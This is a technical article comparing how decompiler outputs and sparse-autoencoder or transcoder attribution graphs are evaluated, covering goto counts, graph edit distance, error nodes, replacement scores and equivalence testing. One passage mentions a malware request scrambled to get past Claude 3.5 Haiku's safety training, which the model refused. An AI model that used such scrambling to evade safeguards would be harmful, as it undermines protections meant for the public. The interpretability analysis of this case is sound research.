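| Common subexpression elimination (sharing repeated expressions) | 1,790 |
| Switch conversion (simplifying assignments in a `switch`) | 1,765 |
| Cross jumping (merging identical code from different paths) | 1,046 |
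| Reordering (copying code to keep frequent paths together) | 708 |
| Loop header optimizations | 629 |
| Inlining of built-in functions | 602 |

Jump threading and cross jumping account for more than half of the total. Jump threading copies code and cross jumping merges it, so a decompiler needs a different remedy for each.

The individual drops depend on the order, however, so the table shows one of many ways to divide the same total. Jump threading accounts for 881 gotos because it went first. Optimizations often build on each other's results, so the drop might have been quite different if jump threading had gone last.

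Some causes remain even when the programmer asks for no optimization, and Basque and colleagues attribute about 17% of spurious gotos to these. For example, GCC always breaks up some `switch` statements, and no setting prevents this. Other gotos appear because the decompiler lacks information that the compiler had. The C function `exit` ends the program, so GCC provides no path out of the call. Without this information, a decompiler will treat whatever code comes next as the continuation of the program, and it may need a goto to express that nonexistent path. The function `error` is even harder to handle, because it returns only when its first argument is zero.

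The count of 3,002 gotos also depends partly on Hex-Rays. Basque and colleagues chose it because they assumed it used only basic patterns, but later found that it uses more patterns than other decompilers. A simpler decompiler would have produced more gotos from the same binaries, and the mix of causes might have been different.

This work was possible because Hex-Rays leaves gotos in its output, and the researchers used them to decide where to look. SAILR still searches for most optimizations only in the code around a goto. DREAM's output would have given the researchers no such starting points. On 953 coreutils functions compiled at O2, a slightly improved Phoenix produced 1,761 gotos. Adding missing patterns reduced this to 1,410, and undoing optimizations reduced it to 666. The source contains 40, so most of the remaining gotos were spurious.

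SAILR's advantage also depends on the compiler. On coreutils programs compiled with Clang and three versions of GCC, SAILR produced about a third as many gotos as Hex-Rays. On 45 functions compiled with Microsoft's compiler, whose source had no gotos, SAILR produced 12 and Hex-Rays 14.

### Testing the distance measure

Graph edit distance revealed what DREAM and rev.ng had done, but it needs testing too. Basque and colleagues checked it against data from a competition that Burk, Pagani and colleagues designed to study how people decompile by hand (*Decomperson*, 2022). Contestants received a binary and had to write source code that compiled to exactly the same instructions. Each time they compiled an attempt, the interface showed which instructions still differed. In the 2020 competition described in *Decomperson*, 188 people submitted code, and 91 reproduced at least one program perfectly.

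Basque and colleagues computed the exact distance to the source for each submission from 30 participants in a small challenge called "winky". The average started at 10.9 and fell as low as 1.0 as the participants kept working. This suggests that the measured distance falls as people get closer to the original program.

This evidence is fairly limited. All 30 participants matched at least half of the binary, so the sample leaves out anyone who got badly stuck. The challenge is not among the 23 that Burk and colleagues list, which makes the data harder to check. Basque and colleagues also associate a low distance with code that is easier to understand. This test can't show that, because the participants were trying to match instructions and nobody measured how well other people could read the results.

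The large comparison raises a more serious doubt about the distance measure. SAILR and Phoenix have the same average distance, 22.64, although Phoenix produced more than three times as many gotos. Hex-Rays did very slightly better than both. In the test on 953 functions, SAILR's improvements removed 62% of the gotos but reduced the total distance by less than 1%. Basque and colleagues objected to cyclomatic complexity partly because it could not distinguish SAILR from Phoenix on the scheduler function, but their own measure barely distinguishes the two over thousands of functions.

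The reason is probably that a control-flow graph records where the program can go, regardless of which statement sends it there. In the scheduler example, Phoenix's `if (!fast) goto A;` followed by `unlock()` has the same graph as the source's `if (fast) unlock();`, so that spurious goto adds nothing to the distance. The other goto does, because it leads to `unlock()` where the source leads to the check on `fast`. Moving that edge takes one deletion and one addition, which would explain the distance of 2. The measure therefore detects copied code and invented conditions well, but it misses many gotos.

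Most of the published distances are also approximations. Exact graph edit distance becomes extremely slow to compute as graphs grow, and Basque and colleagues found it impractical above about 12 nodes. Their approximation splits both graphs into matching regions, each with one way in and one way out, and adds up the distances between matched regions, computing each distance exactly if the regions are small enough. On 506 coreutils functions with fewer than 12 nodes, it gave the exact answer 64% of the time and otherwise overestimated.

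The approximation is most needed for large functions, where it can be far off. For one graph with more than 200 nodes, it gave a distance of 306 when the exact distance was 4. Even for DREAM's version of the scheduler function, it gave 38 when the exact distance was 21.

Errors of this size could affect the averages in the large comparison. The median distance, which a few extreme functions hardly affect, was 8 for SAILR, Hex-Rays, Phoenix and rev.ng, and 10 for DREAM. So on a typical function rev.ng was no further from the source than the others, and its average of 71.29 must come from a minority of functions with very large distances. If these are mostly large functions, the approximation is also least reliable for them. The counts of Boolean operators and calls don't have this problem, so they are better evidence about DREAM and rev.ng.

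Behner and colleagues would rather have a decompiler produce the most understandable output than recover the original source. Malware authors may write poor code or scramble it before compiling, so even an exact copy of their source could be hard to read. This is a reasonable aim for malware analysis, but it requires a way to measure understanding, and Behner and colleagues concede that gotos, complexity and lines of code don't fully measure it.

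Analysts without the source can't compute the distance, but they can compare the number of calls in the decompiled code with the number of call instructions in the binary. A small difference is normal, partly because some decompilers turn inlined library code back into calls, but three times as many calls would be a clear sign that the decompiler had copied code. Goto counts may not help. On 54 functions from the SpyEye malware, only Phoenix produced any gotos, while DREAM used 33 Boolean operators, SAILR 17 and rev.ng one.

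### Other marks that decompilers leave

Decompilers mark gaps in control flow with gotos and other gaps with placeholders, such as Ghidra's `undefined4` for an unknown type. Counting undefined types isn't enough to rank decompilers, because a tool could get to zero by writing `int` every time. That would be wrong in `total_height`, where the heights are floating-point numbers. Language-model tools that replace such placeholders need checking for the same reason.

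Another mark appears in angr's output for `fmt`, a coreutils program that formats text. One line multiplies a width by 187 and divides it by 200. The processor's division instruction takes a number spread over two registers, so angr writes out both halves joined by `CONCAT`, which is not a C operator. The mark is conspicuous, but an experienced reader can see that this is ordinary division and loses little. A single undefined type in the wrong place, however, could hide what a whole function is for. Adding up different kinds of marks therefore gives a fairly meaningless total.

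For each kind of mark, it helps to ask how a tool could remove it without recovering anything, and then to measure that too.

| Mark | What might replace it | What to measure as well |
|---|---|---|
| `goto` | Repeated conditions | Boolean operators, compared with the source or with another tool |
| `goto` | Copied code | Function calls, compared with call instructions in the binary |
| `goto` | Added variables | Variables whose only use is to direct the control flow |
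| `undefined4` | A guessed type | The share of types that are wrong, on programs whose source is available |
| `CONCAT` | An ordinary operator | Results on test inputs, including negative numbers |

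## Measuring the error terms in sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

When a sparse autoencoder can't fully rebuild an activation, it leaves an error, much as a decompiler writes a goto when it can't structure a jump. Researchers can compute this error exactly for any input by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation. That makes it easier to measure than spurious gotos, which look the same as gotos the programmer wrote. But it is harder to tell how an error of a given size affects an explanation.

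### Error in the activations and error in the output

Write x for the activation, x̂ for the autoencoder's reconstruction and e for the error. The usual summary of the error is the *fraction of variance unexplained*, or FVU, which compares the error with how much the activations vary around their average, x̄:

```
x = x̂ + e

FVU = average of |x − x̂|²  /  average of |x − x̄|²
```

The FVU is 0 when reconstruction is perfect and 1 when the autoencoder does no better than always returning the average activation. Many papers instead report the variance explained, which is 1 minus the FVU.

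Researchers can also measure what the error does to the model. A language model's *loss* on a token (a word or piece of a word) is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. The researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction, lets the remaining layers run, and records how much the loss rises. Some researchers compare this with the rise from replacing the activation with zeros:

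```
loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)
```

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 10 or −10 and the second is 1 or −1, independently and equally often. Later layers ignore the first number and use the second to choose between "is" and "are", giving the right word a probability of 98%. The average activation is zero, so the total variance is 100 + 1 = 101. Here are two autoencoders for it:

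| | Autoencoder A | Autoencoder B |
|---|---|---|
| First number | Exact | Shrunk to 8 or −8 |
| Second number | Always 0 | Exact |
| Average squared error | 1 | 4 |
| FVU | 1% | 4% |
| Probability of the right word | 50% | 98% |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Loss recovered | 0% | 100% |

A has the lower FVU, but it reduces the model's predictions to chance. FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, while the effect on the loss depends on how much the later layers use that direction.

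Something similar happens in real models. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, compares autoencoders for the middle layers of two Pythia language models, with eight active features per token. The autoencoders explained 80.7% of the variance in the 70-million-parameter model and 96.1% in the 410-million-parameter model. Inserting the reconstructions raised the loss by 66% in the smaller model and 76.5% in the larger one. The larger model had almost four times the squared error per token but 18 times the total variance, so its FVU was lower.

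The log is good evidence that an autoencoder can explain 96% of the variance and still raise a model's loss substantially. It is much weaker evidence that larger models fare worse, because the confidence intervals for the two losses overlap and every autoencoder had the same small training budget, which probably left the larger ones undertrained. With ten times the training and 32 active features, the larger model's loss rose by 8% and the smaller one's by 10%. With five times the training and eight active features, the rise in the smaller model's loss halved to 33%, but the log has no matching run for the larger model.

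In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found the same kind of disagreement between methods. They kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the result. They measured KL divergence, or how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the original ones. The corrected neurons changed the predictions less than transcoders did, although they left far more variance unexplained. Adding more terms to the correction reduced the unexplained variance but didn't bring the predictions any closer to the originals. Some of the variance that transcoders capture therefore seems to make no difference to the model's predictions.

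### What the errors contain

Sparse autoencoders' errors can be partly predicted from the activation, so they are not just noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested this with linear maps, fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on 97,000 others, using autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. About half of the error vector was predictable, with a range of 15% to 72% across autoencoders. The size of the error was more predictable, with a headline figure of over 90% of its variation and a range of 70% to 95%.

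They also compared autoencoders of different sizes on the same text and found that the larger ones mostly had high error in the same contexts as the smaller ones. A larger dictionary lowers the overall error, but the passages that a smaller one reconstructed badly will probably still have high error.

Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. With the number of active features fixed, linear error in the middle layers shrank as the dictionaries grew, while nonlinear error stayed about the same. They suspect that linear error contains features a larger dictionary would learn and that nonlinear error mostly doesn't. To test this, they trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on linear error reached an FVU of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the other, and its features were about five percentage points more interpretable. These differences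 fit the hypothesis but are too small to settle it.

Leaving out the nonlinear error still hurts the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell by an amount roughly proportional to the size of that part.

Another test compares the effect of the error with that of a random change of the same length. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, repeated Wes Gurnee's version of this test on the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. The autoencoder's errors shifted the model's output about three times as much as random changes did. However, Engels and colleagues cite two later studies in which the gap disappeared when the errors were compared with a more realistic change, in the direction from one real activation to another. So models may be insensitive to random directions because real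 activations seldom differ along them.

Knowing where an error comes from would help circuit analysis. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the errors at one layer of Gemma 2 9B from the autoencoder outputs of the components that feed into it. These predictions accounted for at most about 10% of the total error, so most of the content of an error node still has not been traced to earlier components.

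### Building an attribution graph

In the cross-layer transcoder of *Circuit Tracing*, each feature is computed from the activations at one layer and can contribute to the perceptron outputs of that layer and all later ones. The *replacement model* replaces each perceptron output with the sum of the features' contributions to it.

For the paper's 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, the error was 21.7% with 30 million features and an average of 235 active per token. Errors build up from layer to layer. Even with the best transcoder, the 18-layer replacement model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

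To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on the others) and the numbers it divides by when rescaling its activations, and freeze both. Then, at every layer and position, they subtract the transcoder's prediction from the real perceptron output and add the difference back as a constant, called the error node.

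With all this frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. The edge between them is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

The local replacement model's output matches the original model's exactly by construction, because error nodes supply whatever the features miss. Suppose one number in a perceptron's output is 10. If the features supply 7, the error node supplies the other 3, and if the features supply nothing, it supplies all 10. A transcoder with no features would therefore produce an exact match on every prompt. Similarly, a decompiler could paste the original machine code into its output wherever it failed, and the recompiled program would work perfectly even if the tool had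 decompiled nothing.

### Replacement and completeness scores

The useful thing to measure is the share of influence on the output that passes through features rather than coming from error nodes. *Circuit Tracing* introduces two scores for this, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes them out in full.

The calculation starts by taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling the edges so that those coming into each node add up to 1. Call the resulting table of edges Â. Multiplying Â by itself gives the strength of two-step paths, multiplying again gives three-step paths, and adding them all up gives the total influence B of any node on any other:

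```
B = Â + Â² + Â³ + ...

replacement  = sum of B(output, w) over all tokens w in the prompt

completeness = sum of B(output, v) × f(v)  /  sum of B(output, v)
```

In the last line, v runs over the features and the output, which has a weight of 1. The term f(v) is the share of v's input that doesn't come from error nodes. Every path back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node, and the replacement score is the share that ends at prompt tokens.

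Suppose the output gets 50% of its input from feature P, 40% from feature Q and 10% from an error node. P gets 80% of its input from the prompt and 20% from errors, while Q gets 50% from each.

```
replacement  = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60

completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.79
```

The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because an error anywhere along a path counts against the whole path, whereas the completeness score counts errors one step at a time. Both scores use absolute values, so two edges that cancel still count in full. The scores therefore measure how much influence passes through features, not how much of the output the features add up to.

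*Circuit Tracing* gives both scores for one prompt about reaching patent examiners by telephone. The cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

Path length probably explains much of this gap. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate transcoders. If each step preserves 80% of the influence, about 60% remains after 2.3 steps, while 78% per step leaves about 40% after 3.7. This rough calculation mixes two prompts, but it comes close to the published scores. A method can apparently improve its replacement score greatly by shortening paths, even if it explains each step no better.

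Shorter paths are an improvement only if they correspond to what the model does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small Boolean model with a known multi-step circuit, which a cross-layer transcoder rewrote as a sum of single-step circuits. The transcoder matched the model's behavior but hid its real computation, and widely used sparsity penalties encouraged the rewriting. In *Circuit Tracing*, the separate transcoders show a seven-step path of Copenhagen features for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", and the cross-layer transcoder collapses it into features in layer 1. The separate transcoders also show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If the original model also takes these steps, the cross-layer graph leaves them unexplained, and no error node marks them as missing.

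Error rates in newer work are still high. Zhuo and colleagues trained four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 36 layers, and scored them on the same 100 prompts. They differ in how they choose active features. Cross-Layer TopK, the new method, takes the 360 strongest features across all layers, while Per-Layer TopK takes the ten strongest from each layer.

| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
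|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

Even with the best method, more than a quarter of the variance is unexplained and 38% of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. JumpReLU, the method used in *Circuit Tracing*, leaves the most variance unexplained but has the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths for influence.

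*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a similar FVU of 20% to 30% on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. The models and prompts differ, so these figures don't show that one method is better, but they do show that FVU alone doesn't determine the replacement score.

### Gaps with and without an error node

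A high concentration of error nodes can keep researchers from tracing a circuit, but it also shows them where the explanation stops. One prompt in *Circuit Tracing* is a request for malware, partly scrambled to get past Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety training. The model refuses. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Lindsey and colleagues report in the joint review by several laboratories that error nodes are in many cases too prevalent for researchers to trace the important circuits.

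Frozen attention causes a gap that is much easier to miss. Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, the model answers "B" largely because of a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)" and is active on the correct answer. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depends on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. By default, the graph also omits features that stayed inactive because other features suppressed them. Neither gap produces an error node, so a graph could have perfect scores on both measures and still leave out the most interesting part of the computation.

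### Shrinking the error without explaining more

Some decompilers removed gotos by adding conditions or copying code, and an error term can shrink in similar ways. In the extreme case, a researcher uses all of the model's own neurons as the features. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that this gives a replacement score of 1.0. No error is left, but the researcher still has to interpret the neurons, which feature methods were supposed to help with.

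The table lists less obvious cases, with a number that would expose each one.

| How the error can shrink | What to report beside it |
|---|---|
| More features are active on each token | The average number of active features |
| A dense component does part of the reconstruction | The error without that component |
| The dictionary contains features nobody can label | The scores with unlabeled features counted as error |
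| The dictionary contains features that depend on the random seed | The share of active features that recur in a second training run |
| Features skip steps of the computation | How well the graph predicts the effects of interventions |
| An average combines easy and hard layers | The error in the worst layer |
| The researcher prunes the graph | The scores with pruned nodes counted as error |

In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of active features lowered the FVU by about 9%, and doubling the size of the dictionary lowered it by about 11%. Two methods are therefore comparable only at the same number of active features and the same dictionary size. If the trend continued well beyond the sizes they tested, halving the FVU would take a dictionary about 76 times as large.

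*Dense components.* About half of the error is a linear function of the activation, so a developer could remove roughly that half by adding a linear map to the autoencoder. This would sharply lower the FVU without adding any features. Researchers in the joint review did something similar when they gave transcoders a *skip connection*, a linear path from a layer's input to its output. On GPT-2, this reduced the reconstruction error but didn't improve the replacement score. The FVU counts everything that passes through the skip connection as explained, while the replacement score counts only the part that originated in earlier features.

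Claflin's added component is a harder case. It uses combinations, mostly linear, of the autoencoder's features to predict what the autoencoder misses. Training the two together cut the reconstruction error by 41% and the KL divergence by 52%, so what the component adds matters to the model's behavior. But it has no labels, and in an earlier version Claflin had to train another autoencoder to look for meaning in it.

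Making the replacement model behave more like the original doesn't guarantee a better graph either. In another experiment from the joint review, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, which would look like a large improvement if reported alone, but the FVU hardly changed and the replacement score dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

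Both scores give full credit to any active feature, whether or not anyone understands it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses stricter versions that credit only features its method has grouped by shared meaning. Labels can also be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers looking at text examples thought one feature represented sums ending in 5. When they plotted its activity on all two-digit additions, it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most features can't be checked this completely, and a wrong label doesn't change the scores.

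Some features may not correspond to anything stable in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point and looked for features that appeared in both. These recurring features accounted for 30% of all feature activations when the transcoders had 32,000 features, but only 14% when they had a million. A feature that doesn't recur could still be real, since two runs might divide up the same computation differently, but a researcher should be cautious about building an explanation on it.

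An average over layers can hide large errors in some of them. In Zhuo and colleagues' Per-Layer TopK transcoder, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) averaged 27.6%, but it was over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. If the behavior being studied depends on the middle layers, the average greatly understates the error.

A full attribution graph is too large to read, so researchers prune the nodes with the least influence. If they only deleted nodes and rescaled the remaining edges, they could get a perfect score by deleting the error nodes. The joint review avoids this by adding each removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position. With pruned nodes counted as error, one *Circuit Tracing* graph had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

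The diagrams in papers are usually even simpler, with features merged into a handful of labeled boxes. *Circuit Tracing* deliberately gives no scores for these diagrams because they often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognize a math problem. These omissions are reasonable, but most readers will remember the diagram rather than the full graph, and they can learn little about the diagram from the full graph's score. A researcher who publishes such a diagram should also compute its score, counting everything outside the boxes as error.

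## Testing whether decompiled code behaves like the original

Counting gotos or error nodes can't measure what is left unexplained without being marked as such. In decompiled code, this includes what Gorzynski and Donaldson call *misdecompilations* in *FuzzFlesh*, where the code is valid but behaves differently from the original.

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Researchers therefore check narrower properties, and each method misses different errors.

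### Running fixed tests

The simplest procedure is to recompile the decompiled function, run it on inputs whose correct outputs are known, and compare the results. As with `decode6`, the chosen inputs may miss an error. *Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz) includes a function that scores each item in a list against a piece of text and returns the highest score. A language model reconstructed it with a single variable for both the current score and the best so far, so its version returns the score of the last item. That version passes every test in which the last item has the highest score, including every test with a one-item list.

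Some tests are so weak that a trivial program can pass them. ExeBench, a collection of real C functions with test inputs and outputs, separates out the functions whose tests a program could pass by always returning the same value or by returning its input. Such tests also tend to check only outputs, so they can miss a function that returns the right number but corrupts a global variable that other parts of the program can read.

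### Generating programs and comparing checksums

Another approach is to generate whole test programs that need no input. DecFuzzer, a 2020 tool, starts from random C programs generated by Csmith. Yang and Nagy use and describe the same kind of test in *BIN2WRONG*. They copy the values of a function's local variables into global variables, compile the program, decompile it, repair simple syntax errors and recompile. Both versions then run and print a checksum, a number computed from the final values of the globals. If the checksums differ, the decompiled code behaves differently from the original.

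This test can catch a single wrong constant, as long as its effect reaches a global variable. It can't catch errors in code the program never runs, or in constructs the generator never produces. DecFuzzer's programs contain no `switch` statements, text strings or floating-point constants, and it compiles them only with GCC, with optimization turned off. It also can't handle decompiled code with structs, so it can't detect mistakes in recovering them.

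Yang and Nagy's own tool varies the source code, compiler, optimization settings and executable format together. It found 48 new bugs in seven decompilers, and the developers have confirmed or fixed 30 of them. Even after syntax repairs, only 47.8% of the decompiled programs could be recompiled, so the checksums could not be used to check whether the rest behaved like the originals.

FuzzFlesh checks the path a program takes instead of the values it computes. The tool draws a random control-flow graph, picks a path through it, and writes a program that should follow this path and record each block it visits. In one test, the path went straight from block A to block C, but after CFR, a Java decompiler, processed the program, the path went from A to B to C. FuzzFlesh found 12 new bugs. Six were misdecompilations, and in the other six the decompiler produced no code. FuzzFlesh does not test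 for mistakes in arithmetic.

Generated programs are good for finding decompiler bugs, but a list of bugs doesn't show how often real code triggers them or whether the function an analyst is reading was decompiled correctly.

### Comparing symbolic models

Each test covers only one input. *Symbolic execution* runs a program on unknowns instead of specific values. At each branch, it follows both paths and records which inputs lead down each, producing a formula for the output in terms of the input. A *solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, can then search a huge number of inputs at once.

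Zou, Khan and colleagues, in *D-Helix*, use this method to test Ghidra and angr without needing any source code. One of their examples compares two functions that take a single byte:

```c
/* first version */
if (a == 7 || a == 15) return 1;
return 0;

/* second version */
if ((a & 0xf7) != 7) return 0;
return 1;
```

The second version clears one bit of the input and checks whether the result is 7. In binary, 7 is 00000111 and 15 is 00001111, so they differ only in the cleared bit. D-Helix uses the solver to look for a value of `a` that makes the two return values differ. None of the 256 possible values does, so the functions are equivalent.

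Real functions are too complicated to analyze this way without shortcuts. D-Helix compares only return values, treats global variables as constants and can't handle floating-point arithmetic, which would rule out `total_height`. If the analysis takes too long, D-Helix stops following any branch after two passes, so it could miss an error that appears on the third pass through a loop. It models the result of a call to another function as the sum of the lowest byte of each argument. This often reveals a missing argument, but would probably miss two swapped arguments because their order doesn't change the sum.

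| | Ghidra | angr |
|---|---|---|
| Functions decompiled | about 55,400 | about 37,600 |
| Recompiled after automatic repairs | 40,129 | 16,910 |
| Compared successfully | 36,628 | 15,877 |
| Found to differ | 443 | 4,071 |

D-Helix compared only about two-thirds of the functions that Ghidra had decompiled, and it found a difference in 1.2% of those. For angr, it compared fewer than half and found a difference in about a quarter of those. Zou and colleagues identified 25 distinct bugs in the two decompilers, 17 of them previously unknown.

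One of the Ghidra bugs turned the condition `temp3 < 128` into `(char)iVar1 < -0x80`, where `-0x80` is −128. The decompiled line looks ordinary, but a signed byte can only hold values from −128 to 127, so the original condition is always true and the decompiled one is always false. Two of Ghidra's simplification rules together caused the bug, and switching off either one fixed it.

Zou and colleagues also checked samples of D-Helix's verdicts by hand and found few mistakes. The errors it missed all had the same cause. D-Helix relies on the decompiler it is checking to determine which arguments a function takes, so when the decompiler gets this wrong, the comparison can be wrong too.

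### Aligning instructions

The methods above need code that compiles, and much decompiled code doesn't. Dramko and colleagues' tool, codealign, compares decompiled code with the original source without compiling or running either.

Codealign starts by assuming that arguments in the same position are equal, as are identical constants. It then matches two instructions if they perform the same operation on matched values under matched conditions, and repeats this until it finds no more matches. For a loop, it assumes the values match at the start of one pass and tries to show that they still match at the start of the next. If it can't, it withdraws every match that depended on the assumption.

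One of their examples is a function that sends a message and, if only part of it goes out, tries again with the rest. With shorter names, its loop looks like this:

```c
while (sent < len) {
    n = write(fd, msg + sent, len - sent);
    if (n <= 0) return 0;
    sent += n;
}
return 1;
```

A language model that had been given Hex-Rays' output produced this instead:

```c
for (i = 0; i < len; i += len) {
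    if ((i = write(fd, msg + i, len - i)) <= 0)
        return 0;
}
return 1;
```

If `write` sends the whole message at once, both versions return 1, which means success. If it sends only half, the original calls `write` again to send the rest. The model's version adds the full length to `i`, leaves the loop and returns 1 with half of the message unsent. A test would have to simulate a partial write to reveal the difference.

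In its normal mode, codealign matches nothing in the two loops, because they aren't equivalent. Its looser mode keeps matches inside a loop even when the loop as a whole fails to match. In that mode, only the two additions are unmatched, which locates the error more precisely than most other methods would.

Dramko and colleagues trained three small language models to turn Hex-Rays' output back into source code. Only about 14% to 17% of the results matched the source completely. The true share of correct results must be higher, because codealign misses equivalent code that is written differently, such as `1<<5` and `0x20`, which both equal 32.

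They also compared codealign's results with unit test results on ExeBench functions and found a correlation of 0.52. They examined 50 of the disagreements by hand. In 36, the two functions were equivalent but written differently, so the tests were right. In four, the tests had passed an incorrect function.

codealign can also accept code that it should reject. A program that prints "A" and then "B" matches one that prints them in the opposite order, because the tool considers each call separately. It ignores types as well, so it would probably miss an error like angr's `unsigned` in `nested_if_deep`.

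### Swapping a function into the real program

Most of these tests take a function out of its program. Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DecompileBench*, put the decompiled function back. They used OSS-Fuzz, a service that continually runs open-source programs on automatically varied inputs to find crashes, and took 23,400 functions from 130 of its projects. For each function, they followed these steps:

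1. Compile the function separately and decompile it.
2. Recompile the result, together with the declarations that the original function needed.
3. Change the start of the function in the real program so that it jumps to the recompiled version.
4. Run the program on saved inputs and count how often each branch goes each way.
5. Compare the counts with those from a run that uses the original function in the same way.

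The test treats the function as equivalent only if all the counts match. This can reveal damage that a test of return values would miss. For instance, if the decompiled function corrupts a global variable, another part of the program may later take a different branch. But the test misses errors that never change a branch. A version of `total_height` that added up the wrong field would pass if the program only printed the result. The test also covers only the saved inputs, and it doesn't show where an error is.

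The table gives averages over five optimization levels. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 are general-purpose language models that rewrote Hex-Rays' output. MLM and LLM4Decompile are models built for decompilation.

| Tool | Recompiled | Same branch counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 58.3% | 41.8% |
| Ghidra | 41.3% | 27.8% |
| RetDec | 35.4% | 15.5% |
| angr | 22.1% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 34.6% |
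| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.3% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| MLM | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| LLM4Decompile | 26.4% | 16.4% |

GPT-4o mini's code recompiled about as often as Hex-Rays' code but behaved correctly much less often. In one case, the model renamed an external function that the code calls from `xmlSAX2ErrMemory` to `handle_xml_memory_error`, which doesn't exist. The compiler gives only a warning when it builds a shared library, so the code counts as recompiled and then fails when it runs.

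The language models did better on readability. Gao and colleagues had another language model compare pairs of outputs and turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. MLM scored 1581 and Hex-Rays 1162, although MLM's code was equivalent to the original less than half as often as Hex-Rays's. All the language models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

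### Why accuracy figures differ

Published figures for the same decompiler vary widely. The 2024 evaluation that introduced DSmith, another test generator, found Hex-Rays about 55% accurate at almost every optimization level. In DecompileBench, Hex-Rays's equivalence rate fell from 52.3% without optimization to 36.1% at O3, the highest level tested.

The test material accounts for some of the gap. DSmith generates its own programs and leaves out `switch` statements, strings and floating-point constants, which are all common in real software. The two tests also define correct behavior differently. Comparing the values of variables and comparing branch counts detect different errors, so the two figures could differ even on the same programs.

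How a test treats code that doesn't build can matter even more. DecompileBench counts a function that fails to recompile as not equivalent, so no tool can score higher in the second column of the table than in the first. D-Helix leaves such functions out, and it found errors in 1.2% of the Ghidra functions it compared. DecompileBench counted 27.8% of Ghidra's functions as equivalent. Taken separately, these two results would give opposite impressions of the same decompiler.

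### Searching for a counterexample

Hu, Wang and Leach (2026), in *Revisiting Re-executability*, combine several of these methods in a system called SymDec, which repairs decompiled code as well as testing it. They illustrate the need for it with a function that checks whether a request fits inside a buffer, an area of memory of limited size. The request has an offset, which is where it starts, and a length. A check of this kind could look like this:

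```c
/* original */
if (length > capacity || offset > capacity - length)
    return REJECT;

/* decompiled candidate */
if (offset + length > capacity)
    return REJECT;
```

The candidate is shorter and seems to do the same thing. With a capacity of 100 and a length of 16, both versions accept an offset of 84, where the request ends exactly at the end of the buffer, and both reject 85. A careful tester would probably try these two values and be satisfied.

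But the numbers are 32-bit unsigned integers, so a sum above 4,294,967,295 wraps around and starts again from 0. If the offset is 4,294,967,280 and the length is 16, the sum should be 4,294,967,296, but the computer gets 0. Since 0 is less than 100, the candidate accepts a request that starts about four billion bytes past the end of the buffer. The original instead subtracts the length from 100, which gives 84, and rejects the request because the offset is greater than that.

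Random testing is unlikely to find this error. With these values for capacity and length, only 16 of the 4.3 billion possible offsets trigger it, or about one in 270 million. A solver can find one directly by searching for an input that satisfies both the original's condition for rejecting and the candidate's condition for accepting.

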